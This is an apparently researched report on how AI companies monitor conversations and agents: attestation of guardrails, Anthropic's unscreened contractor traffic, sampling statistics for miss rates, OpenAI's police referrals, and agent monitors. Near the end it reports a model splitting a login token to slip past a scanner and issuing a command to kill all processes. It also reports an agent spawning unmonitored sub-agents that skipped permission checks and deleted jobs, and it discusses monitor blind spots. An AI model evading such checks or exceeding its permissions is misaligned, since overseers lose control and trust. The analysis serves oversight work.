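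The groups Anthropic names are customers and cloud partners. None of them represents the employees whose conversations the software reads, which matters when a flag is wrong. If OpenAI restricted the bank's account by mistake, the bank could appeal but the engineer could not, even though his employer would receive the alert and could discipline him for it. Neither company described a way for him to see or contest the alert.

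### Software that can read what staff cannot

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot see it. Both announcements omit this distinction. To scan a conversation, the company's software has to decrypt and read it, wherever the customer stores it.

The customer's keys protect the stored copy from someone who steals the disk or an employee who opens the storage system, but not from the program that has permission to decrypt it. Whoever writes that program decides what it sends out. OpenAI's version sends a category and a severity, but a revised version could send a paragraph of the conversation.

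The narrow signal gives real protection as long as the program stays the same. With 20 categories and five severity levels (numbers chosen for illustration), each alert would have one of 100 possible values. That is less than seven bits of information, too little to encode even a short word as ordinary text.

OpenAI answers that its systems return limited signals "without exposing the underlying prompts or responses to OpenAI personnel". Anthropic similarly restricts access on its side to automated monitoring systems. Both answers concern access by people, so the objection about software still stands. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claim until the company published the technical white paper it had promised for September.

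Keeping the text with the customer may also affect what a court can obtain. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never held their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

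### Checking verdicts without the text

In the worked example from the first section, the AI reviewer forwards about 186 cases, of which about 100 are false alarms. If OpenAI received only the category and severity of each case, it could not tell the false alarms from the real cases. It would learn of a mistake when a customer chose to share the conversation.

Customers have much more reason to share conversations that clear them than ones that don't, so the evidence OpenAI receives will probably overstate how often flags are false alarms. If OpenAI adjusted the reviewer to fit that evidence, it could make the reviewer too lenient and raise the miss rate.

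Anthropic's arrangement could produce better figures, because security teams report back on the cases they review. If they reported honestly on every case, Anthropic could calculate the reviewer's precision without reading any transcripts. But according to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers train classifiers on customers' content, so the software would not learn directly from the conversations it misjudged.

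The customer is in a better position than the AI company to look for conversations that a classifier missed, because the customer's storage also holds conversations that were never flagged. By contrast, under AWS's standard rule for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS retains only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, so its store contains nothing that the classifier missed.

The bank could look for misses by staging attacks through its own account, by agreement with Anthropic, and counting the resulting Safety Cases. This would work better than reading conversations at random when only one in 100,000 is dangerous, even if the bank has all the traffic. If 40 of 50 staged attacks produced a case, the miss rate for attacks of that kind would be about 20%. The test would be less informative about methods that the bank's testers had not thought of.

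### When the customer is the abuser

If the engineer is attacking his employer, the bank's security team will want to stop him. But if the head of security is involved, or if the firm exists to carry out attacks, the alert goes to someone who will dismiss it. That person also learns which activity the software can detect.

OpenAI's design handles this better, because OpenAI receives its own signal and can close the account without the customer's cooperation. But it may have to do so based on a category and a severity, without being able to read the conversation first. In Anthropic's announcement, the next step is up to the customer, whose "people take it from there".

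Both companies offer these systems only to eligible customers, which should keep out some firms set up for abuse. Vetting helps less when an established customer's own managers are responsible for the abuse. When AWS's detectors on Bedrock find a possible violation, AWS can also ask the customer to explain its use of the service, and it can suspend a customer that does not reply. A customer that lies convincingly can still avoid suspension.

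A customer that controls the storage could also edit a conversation before sharing it in an appeal. The AI company could detect this by keeping a hash of each conversation and comparing it with a hash of the version the customer submits. Neither company described such a check when it announced its system.

### How attestation works

Attestation is cryptographic evidence from hardware that a particular program is running. The bank could use it to check the AI company's promises about its software. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Phones use such areas to protect fingerprint checks, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing".

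Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply the method to guardrails, which are programs that check what an AI agent reads, writes or does. An agent's developer may claim to use a guardrail and then skip it to save money. The system lets a user check the claim without seeing the developer's private agent. Applied to an AI reviewer, it would work as follows:

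1. The hardware loads the reviewer program and computes a measurement, m, which is a hash of the program.
2. The program reads the input x, here the bank's conversations, and produces a result r, such as "cyberattack, high severity".
3. The program computes the hash d = H(x, r). The hardware signs a document containing m and d with a key that the program's operator cannot extract.
4. The bank checks the signature, compares m with the measurement of the published code, and hashes its own copies of x and r to see whether they give d.

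If everything matches, the published program produced that result from those conversations. OpenAI does not have the conversations, so it could not recompute d. But Jin and colleagues also allow d to be a hash of the result alone, which would let OpenAI confirm that an alert came from the approved program without seeing what the program had read.

The bank could also configure its key service to release the decryption key only to a program with the approved measurement. If the AI company changed the program to export whole paragraphs, the measurement would change and the program would get no key. This would largely answer the objection about software, provided someone trustworthy had read the approved code and confirmed that it sent out only the category and severity.

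Jin and colleagues tested their system with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on AWS hardware. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification caught every change. Running inside the protected environment made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second to produce. These delays could be acceptable for a reviewer that reads stored conversations.

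Cost may be a bigger obstacle. The machine they used cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent. It cost more mainly because the whole guardrail program and its operating system had to fit in protected memory.

### What attestation leaves open

A program can pass all of these checks and still misclassify conversations. One of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues ran was Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta. On a public set of chats, it caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and only 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. Each of its mistakes could carry a valid attestation, so Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

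Their experiments also show that an attestation can easily fail to cover the judging model. The protected program called Llama Guard 3 through an outside service instead of running it directly. The attestation established how the program made the call, but the user still had to trust the service to run the right model and return its real answer. To avoid this gap, an AI company would have to run the reviewer's model on attested hardware, which is much harder for a large reasoning model than for a small filter.

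The checker must also trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. In these experiments, that was AWS, which measured the program and protected the signing key. If AWS used the same method for the safeguards it operates on Bedrock, customers would rely on AWS both to run the reviewer and to vouch for it.

A bank can interpret the measurement only if it knows which code produced it, but if that code is published, attackers could study it to find out what the reviewer misses. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer could work out how to jailbreak an open-source guardrail. As a compromise, an independent auditor could read the code in private and publish only the measurement of the version it approved.

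OpenAI did not mention attestation when it previewed Private Safety Processing, but one of its engineers has publicly argued for it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali says that attestation and confidential computing can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that their guarantees are easier to audit than a written policy. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, also lists difficulties, including software updates, appeals and incidents.

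Updates are a problem because any change to the program changes its measurement. Suppose attackers discover that a certain phrase makes the reviewer dismiss their conversations. OpenAI could write a fix within hours, but the bank's key service would not release the key to the new version until somebody approved it. The bank would have to choose between running a reviewer with a known flaw and giving its key to code that nobody outside OpenAI had read.

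Attestation also covers only the conversations that reach the program. If a faulty setting lets some of the bank's traffic bypass the reviewer, no check fails, because there is no signed document to check. The AI company could detect this by comparing the number of requests its model answered with the number the attestations cover. If the model answered 10,000 requests and the attestations covered 9,400, the company would have no evidence that the reviewer read the other 600.

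## The contractor chats Anthropic's filters did not screen

For eleven months, Anthropic's models answered contractors' requests that its biological-weapons classifiers did not screen. Outside firms hire these contractors to chat with Claude and rate its answers so that Anthropic can train its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap on August 14, 2026, in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks its models pose.

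### One setting, two safeguards

Anthropic released its first models with these blocking classifiers in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractors' platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access in that time, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

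A setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use turned off the blocking and the logging, so the company had no list of suspicious conversations to give a reviewer.

Anthropic's October 2024 plan, which it still publishes with its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), has four layers of protection: control over who gets access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Each layer is meant to catch what the earlier ones miss. Where a partner needs weaker filters, the plan relies on vetting to compensate.

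On the contractor platforms, a single setting turned off real-time screening and left later reviewers without any flags. The remaining safeguard was the vetting of contractors, which Anthropic had delegated to its vendors. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who tries to provoke harmful answers to test the model.

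A few contractors did break the rules in another way, by exploiting a flaw to obtain an API key and using models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the rule-breaking from an outside tip in April 2026, the same month the larger gap closed. The inquiry may also have exposed the missing classifiers, but The Next Web does not connect the two or explain how Anthropic found the gap.

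The gap would have been hard to spot from the number of flags. Engineers often set an alarm for a sudden drop in a count, but the contractor platforms had produced no flags since the classifiers were introduced, so there was no drop to detect.

### The late search

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could screen them afterwards. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as it normally does with business customers' data, it could not have screened about ten of the eleven months of conversations.

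The company instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content and ran it over every human turn from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff then sorted them by origin and read some of them:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | No reading reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
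| Other contractor conversations | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, whose information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic reasoned that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi doubts this because an attacker may be stuck on one step that a single exchange could solve.

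A contractor could also spread a long project over many short chats, since the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. Anthropic itself justifies its 30-day rule by arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

The company also corrected its previous risk report, from February 2026, which had not considered the contractor platforms. It now rates the chemical and biological risk at that time as "low" rather than "very low". It added that, given the discovery, similar problems were more likely to exist. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask outsiders to review these reports but has not done so for this one.

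The classifiers have run on the contractor platforms since April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions separate new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls address the same kind of mistake, a setting that removes protection without anyone noticing, but they apply to employees' agents, not contractors' chats.

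### What the 62 transcripts can establish

Staff read all 62 flagged transcripts from ordinary contractor work and found no clear misuse, so Sonnet 5's precision at finding real misuse in that group was about zero.

Anthropic would see that result if no contractor had sought a weapon, or if one had done so in terms that Sonnet 5 did not recognise. If a contractor asked about a dangerous technique under an obscure laboratory name, the transcript would go unflagged, and reviewing flagged transcripts would not reveal it, however many there were.

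The low precision is mildly reassuring, since a detector that flags many harmless conversations probably has a low threshold and so may miss fewer harmful ones. But a detector can be oversensitive to alarming words and still miss carefully worded questions. The Next Web describes the scan as covering human turns. If Sonnet 5 did not also read Claude's answers, it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous reply.

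### The rule of three

To learn about the unflagged exchanges, somebody has to read a random sample of them. If staff choose the ones that look suspicious, they repeat the detector's judgement or substitute their own.

Suppose that staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges at random and find nothing harmful. The share of harmful exchanges could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss something rare. A standard calculation shows how large the share could be:

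1. Let p be the true share of harmful exchanges. The chance that one random exchange is harmless is 1 − p.
2. The chance that all n exchanges in the sample are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. Find the p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n.

The sample of 3,000 exchanges contained no harmful ones, so the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the share that were harmful. That is 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges. If there were more harmful exchanges than that, the chance of finding none in a sample this size would be less than 5%.

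| Random exchanges read, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful share | Upper bound out of 133 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,330,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 133,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 13,300 |
| 4 million | 0.000075% | about 100 |

A clean sample of 3,000 could not rule out that contractors sent as many as 133,000 harmful messages, though nobody has grounds to think they sent that many. To lower that upper bound to 100, staff would have to read four million exchanges. At a minute each, that would take about 67,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

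These figures assume that the readers recognise every harmful exchange they read. If they noticed only half, the ceiling for a clean sample of 3,000 would double to about 266,000.

Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning. By the same rule, up to about one in ten, or nearly 40 transcripts, could still be clearly concerning. This matters because Anthropic itself named a red-teaming job as a likely way in for an attacker, who could ask questions for a real attack under cover of an exercise. A small team could have read the other 348 in a few days.

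Counting contractors may be more useful than counting exchanges, since the main worry is a contractor who returns to the same subject for weeks. If investigators picked 300 of the 50,000 contractors at random, examined everything each had written and found no one doing this, the upper bound would be 1% of contractors, or 500 people. That would mean examining about 800,000 exchanges, so investigators would probably need a model to summarise them, and the result would depend on what the model left out.

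Reading a random sample works much better on conversations an AI reviewer has dismissed than on those that were never flagged. In the worked example of 10 million conversations, the reviewer dismisses about 9,910 that were flagged, of which nine or ten are dangerous. A random 3,000 of these would contain about three dangerous ones and take 500 hours to read at ten minutes each. A random 3,000 of the never-flagged conversations would almost certainly contain none, because only five of the nearly 10 million are dangerous.

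Some real failures are rarer still. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. If each of the four cases had occupied a single transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about one chance in 40,000 of including any. Only a search of the whole collection had a realistic chance of finding them. The value of such a search depends on how often the searching model misses such cases.

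### Planted conversations

A company can measure those misses by planting test conversations with known answers, like the attacks the bank could stage through its own account. If the reviewer flags 180 of 200 harmful ones, it has missed 10% of them, and its true miss rate for conversations of that kind is probably between 7% and 15%.

A full scan with a known miss rate can support a far stronger conclusion than a random sample. Let m be the share of harmful transcripts that the scan misses, and K the total number of harmful transcripts. If the scan misses each one independently, the chance that it misses all of them is mᴷ. The table gives the largest K for which that chance is above 5%, assuming none of the flagged transcripts turned out to be real misuse.

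| Miss rate of the scan | Harmful transcripts that could remain after a scan that found none |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 28 |
| 99% | 298 |

Even a poor scan of every transcript would set a lower upper limit on the number of harmful ones than finding none in a sample of 3,000, provided that the company knows how often the scan misses them. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on Sonnet 5's miss rate, which neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports.

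Anthropic may already have had the material to estimate Sonnet 5's miss rate. The same traffic included red-teaming exercises, and the company knew that those assigned to extract biological information contained a harmful request. Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of these transcripts, but The Next Web does not give the total. Sonnet 5 would have missed about 6% if there were 400 transcripts and about 91% if there were 4,000.

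Anthropic uses models to scan logs of its own staff's AI agents, and a second automated stage removes likely false alarms before people read what is left. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. A company can count such losses only by testing with cases it already knows are real. Without such a test, the second stage would have looked like a great success, because reviewers would have received far fewer false alarms.

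Planted tests can also detect that a safeguard has stopped running. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the engineering lessons of the case, recommends regularly feeding known violations into a filter and treating any that get through as evidence that the filter has failed. Even a crude test, such as sending one blatant request for a weapon through the contractor platform each day, would have exposed the gap on the first day.

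A test of the classifiers has to use the same route as the traffic it is meant to check. A test request sent through Anthropic's public app would have reached working classifiers, so the test would have passed even though the contractor platform was unscreened. A company therefore needs to test every route to its models, with the same account settings that real users have on that route.

Measuring the miss rate is harder than checking that the filter runs, because it requires realistic conversations, and the people who write them will mostly use methods they already know. The misses also may not be independent. If one contractor used a code word that Sonnet 5 did not recognize, Sonnet 5 could miss all of that contractor's transcripts, and the ceilings in the table would be too low.

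An AI reviewer may also recognise a test, and models sometimes behave differently when they detect an evaluation. A planted conversation can stand out because it is unusually tidy or because the account has no history. The company has to hide the test from the reviewer but record elsewhere that it is a test, so that nobody bans the account or calls the police. A convincing test about biological weapons may also contain dangerous information.

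Random samples avoid some of these problems because they contain what people actually wrote, including methods no tester imagined. But they reduce privacy, since staff must read the conversations of people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. A company could use planted tests to measure how well the reviewer handles known dangers, and keep random reading mainly for dismissed cases, where a few hundred hours can find real mistakes.

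### Recording that the reviewer ran

An empty log of flags can mean that nothing happened or that nobody was recording. A tamper-evident log would not have helped Anthropic here, because nobody altered or deleted an entry. An audit trail also needs a coverage record of when the reviewer ran, on which traffic and on what share of it.

The table below is an example of such a record for one day. The figures are invented, although 400,000 exchanges is close to the contractor platforms' real daily average.

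| Platform | Exchanges answered | Exchanges screened | Flags | Planted tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat app | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,100 | 10 of 10 |
| Contractor platform | 400,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The column beside the flags shows that nobody had screened the contractor platform's chats. An auditor who saw only the flags might mistake that platform for the safer of the two.

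The counts of answered and screened exchanges have to come from separate systems, or one setting could set both to zero. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests that an independent service write a receipt for each request before the model processes it, with an identifier and the configuration version in use. A program could then match the receipts against the screening records and report any gap. The post also recommends that logging continue whenever someone turns blocking off, since a company may have good reasons to let a red-teamer's request through but rarely has a good reason to leave it unlogged.

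If a company screens only a sample, the record has to state the share. ai.rud.is lists the rates for Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitors cover some traffic from common agent software completely. They also cover 25% of potentially impactful actions by coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. The rate for all remaining traffic is 0.02%, which Anthropic does not apply consistently. If the monitor picks requests independently at the 0.2% rate, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100 harmful requests from an agent. A month without alerts would mean much less at that rate than with complete coverage.

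The total number of cases examined is not enough either. Anthropic reported three security incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs of its models. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked what period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there had been no other incidents. With a coverage record, readers could see what the runs covered and how far anyone could rule out other incidents.

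Each exemption needs its own entry recording who approved it, what traffic it covers and when it ends. The setting that caused the contractor gap was meant for internal use but applied to about 50,000 outsiders. If it had expired after a month, somebody would have had to renew it and might have asked why so many people needed it.

The same risk report describes another failure caused by old instructions. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent followed outdated instructions and started further agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm it. Anthropic had no monitoring record to examine, unlike in the contractor case, where it could go back to the transcripts.

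## When OpenAI's automated systems pass a case to a person

A company that can show its reviewer ran on every conversation must still decide which flagged conversations a person should read, and which of those to report outside the company. OpenAI has described three routes by which its automated systems pass a case to a person. They cover threats of violence, users who may be at risk of harming themselves, and AI agents that may be overstepping their instructions.

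### Threats of violence

OpenAI's process for possible violence would apply to the man who asked when his former employer's lobby was unguarded. A small team would review his conversation and, if it saw signs of serious real-world harm, send it for a deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a limited subset of cases. Investigators rate the overall risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

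OpenAI has loosened these criteria. Investigators can now find an imminent risk even if the chat doesn't mention a target, means or timing, because someone may be close to an attack without having typed those details. In the lobby case, for example, the man mentioned a place and asked about a time but never mentioned a weapon.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for users' data in the first half of the year: 620 that did not ask for content, 146 that did, and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI made more referrals in those three months than the 174 content and emergency requests it received in the earlier six, though far fewer than the total number of requests.

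Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown of the 200+ referrals. Nobody outside the company can tell how many led the police to a real danger, or how many cases the investigators considered and decided not to refer. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report on violence prevention in early 2027, which could include both numbers.

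### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected the ChatGPT account of a school shooter in Canada, and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) adds that the account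 was detected for "furtherance of violent activities" and that OpenAI considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

The detector flagged the case, and people read it. A rule requiring a human reader would have changed nothing, because the disputed decision came after they had read it.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company learned of her second account only after the police published her name. A banned user also learns that the company has noticed something, which may make the next account harder to find.

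O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under its newer, more flexible criteria if it discovered the account today. She dated the work on those criteria to "several months ago", and Global News could not get OpenAI to say exactly when they took effect. If they were in force before February 10, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had previously banned for violence, and might have contacted the RCMP before the attack.

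Solomon later made a similar request, asking the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The company can do this only if it still has the text.

Canada's AI Safety Institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols in April and began writing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town the same month. The Logic reported that ministers had already warned they would legislate through planned bills on privacy and online harms if OpenAI did not change its practice. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* argues that minimum standards set by legislation such as Bill C-34 would give regulators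 a basis for accountability that they now lack. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, warns that only restricting who may use chatbots would leave companies with no rule on what to do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

The victims and their families have sued OpenAI in California. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported 30 more suits from witnesses in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed these suits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province also sued on September 21. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. No court has tested the allegations.

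Accounts differ on who made the decision in June 2025. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes about a dozen employees who debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province alleges the review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership refused. If the first account is right, the staff may have correctly applied a bad criterion. If the second is right, the criterion may have been adequate, but leadership overruled the people applying it. These faults need different remedies, and a record made at the time would show which one occurred.

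Outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was right, because nobody has made the conversation public. The province asked OpenAI for it, and OpenAI refused. The province argues in its filing that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. Whether it could have depends on what the attacker wrote and what the police would have found and been able to do.

### A referral that led to an arrest

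OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man in Florida to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today. He had begun writing about the break-up in March. In May, federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his chats. By then he was threatening her family too. An officer who read the file saw signs of rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

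The police arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, under a deal that gave him eight years' probation and no prison term.

The police could check things that OpenAI could not. The woman had saved screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her directly. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). A reviewer who has only the chat has to guess whether such a claim is true.

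The file given to the sheriff contained the man's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Without them, it is hard to tell whether he made a threat unprompted or in answer to a question, and whether the chatbot discouraged him or played along. Investigators, and anyone who later checks whether the referral was justified, need both sides of a conversation to rule out fiction or role play.

This case is weak evidence about the looser criteria. The man had named his target and a deadline and described his method, so a strict reading of "imminent and credible" would probably have covered him too.

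### Alerts to a trusted contact or a parent

An adult user can nominate one other adult they know as OpenAI's contact for concerns about self-harm, and that person must accept within a week. If the monitoring systems later detect a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation first. SecurityBrief reports that a trained team then assesses the case before any alert goes out.

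OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. The company acknowledges that a notification to the user's trusted contact may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. The notification tells the contact only that something the user wrote raised a concern about self-harm, and suggests getting in touch. It leaves out transcripts and details of the chat, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults*.

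The short message protects the user's privacy, but the contact cannot tell from it how urgent the danger is. They can usually find out with a phone call. A mistaken alert leads to an awkward conversation with a friend the user chose, which is less harmful than the visit from armed officers that a mistaken police referral can bring. The user can also remove the contact at any time.

Human review of every alert guards against false alarms, but not against cases the automated system fails to raise.

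Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but it shares only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. Constantin reports that since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

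OpenAI is preparing another alert, which will tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. Under safeguards announced in October, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and an account can be paused after this happens several times. Unless a person checks the pause, a parent could receive a warning based entirely on automated decisions. A teenager whose account was paused over a war story would then have to explain the story to his parents before anyone at OpenAI had read it.

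### Monitors that watch AI agents

OpenAI also uses AI reviewers to monitor AI agents, which write code, run commands and use other software with little supervision. The company has described three of these reviewers.

| | OpenAI's internal coding agents | Long-running model inside OpenAI | Customers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described in | March 2026 | July 2026 | Developer documentation |
| What the monitor reads | The whole session, after it ends | The whole session as it develops | The model's reasoning and actions, after a delay |
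| What it can do | Alert staff | Pause the session and alert the user | Alert the customer; stop some conversations |
| Who decides what happens next | OpenAI's safety and security teams | The user who started the session | The customer's staff |

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, which reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it, and no real session reached the highest level. People therefore had to investigate at most about one session in 10,000.

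Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly on unusual or local set-ups. If there were 20 million sessions in total, almost 20,000 could have gone unmonitored. An agent on a non-standard set-up may also have fewer of the other safeguards.

The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is some evidence of a low miss rate, but its strength depends on the number of reports, which Tarre does not give. If there were 30, the miss rate for incidents of that sort could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. The monitor's worst misses may also be too subtle for employees to notice and report. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic. Its monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company noted that the test was easier than real use in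 several ways.

In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, then withdrew it after the model repeatedly bypassed restrictions. In one session, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never received the whole token. A check that reviewed each action separately could easily have passed every step.

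The new monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) follows the entire session and can pause it. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays were an imperfect test because the model did not always misbehave again.

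In one of the missed incidents, which OpenAI rated "low" severity, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. That rating is fair if OpenAI based it on the outcome, but a rating based on what the command would have done might be higher. A company that reports only severe misses can reduce its reported count by changing how it rates them.

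The user who receives the alert can examine the session and let the model continue if it was a false alarm. That user knows the task best, but also wants it finished and may be tired of interruptions. OpenAI made the first version of the system deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. OpenAI says this did not weaken the safeguards.

**Customers' agents.** OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a similar check for businesses that build agents on its models. It looks for agents that misread their instructions when the stakes are high, for example when they transfer sensitive data or delete things. What it can do depends on how the customer's software connects to the model:

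- It monitors requests through the Responses API, the newer of two interfaces, and can stop a conversation if the request uses one of three mechanisms that let the system recognise its continuation.
- It monitors other requests through the same interface and can send alerts about them, but it does not stop the conversation.
- It does not cover requests through the older Chat Completions API, although other safety checks still apply.

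A business could therefore lose the monitor's protection through a routine choice of interface, without anybody having decided to give it up.

The monitor works after the event, so an agent may already have deleted a database before it stops. OpenAI tells customers to halt the agent, keep their own records and have a responsible person compare the agent's actions with the customer's request. The alert contains little to help them. Its reason field holds at most a category and may be empty, for instance for customers with zero data retention. A field marking a request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered the block. The company warns that the alerts do not provide "a complete audit history", so customers who want an audit trail have to build their own.

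### The cost rule

On each route, an automated system has to decide when a case is worth a person's time. A simple rule from decision theory compares the average cost of reading a case with the average cost of dismissing it:

1. Let p be the probability that the case is harmful, R the cost of a human review and M the cost of missing a harmful case.
2. Dismissing the case costs M if it is harmful and nothing otherwise, which averages p × M.
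3. Reading the case costs R. For now, assume that the reader recognises every harmful case and that the company then prevents the harm.
4. Reading is cheaper when R is less than p × M, so the system should escalate when **p > R/M**.

If a ten-minute review in the worked example with 10 million conversations costs $10 and a miss costs $100,000 on average, the threshold for human review is 10/100,000, or 0.01%. A person should then read any case with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Both dollar figures are invented, and the second averages harms that range from harassment to murder.

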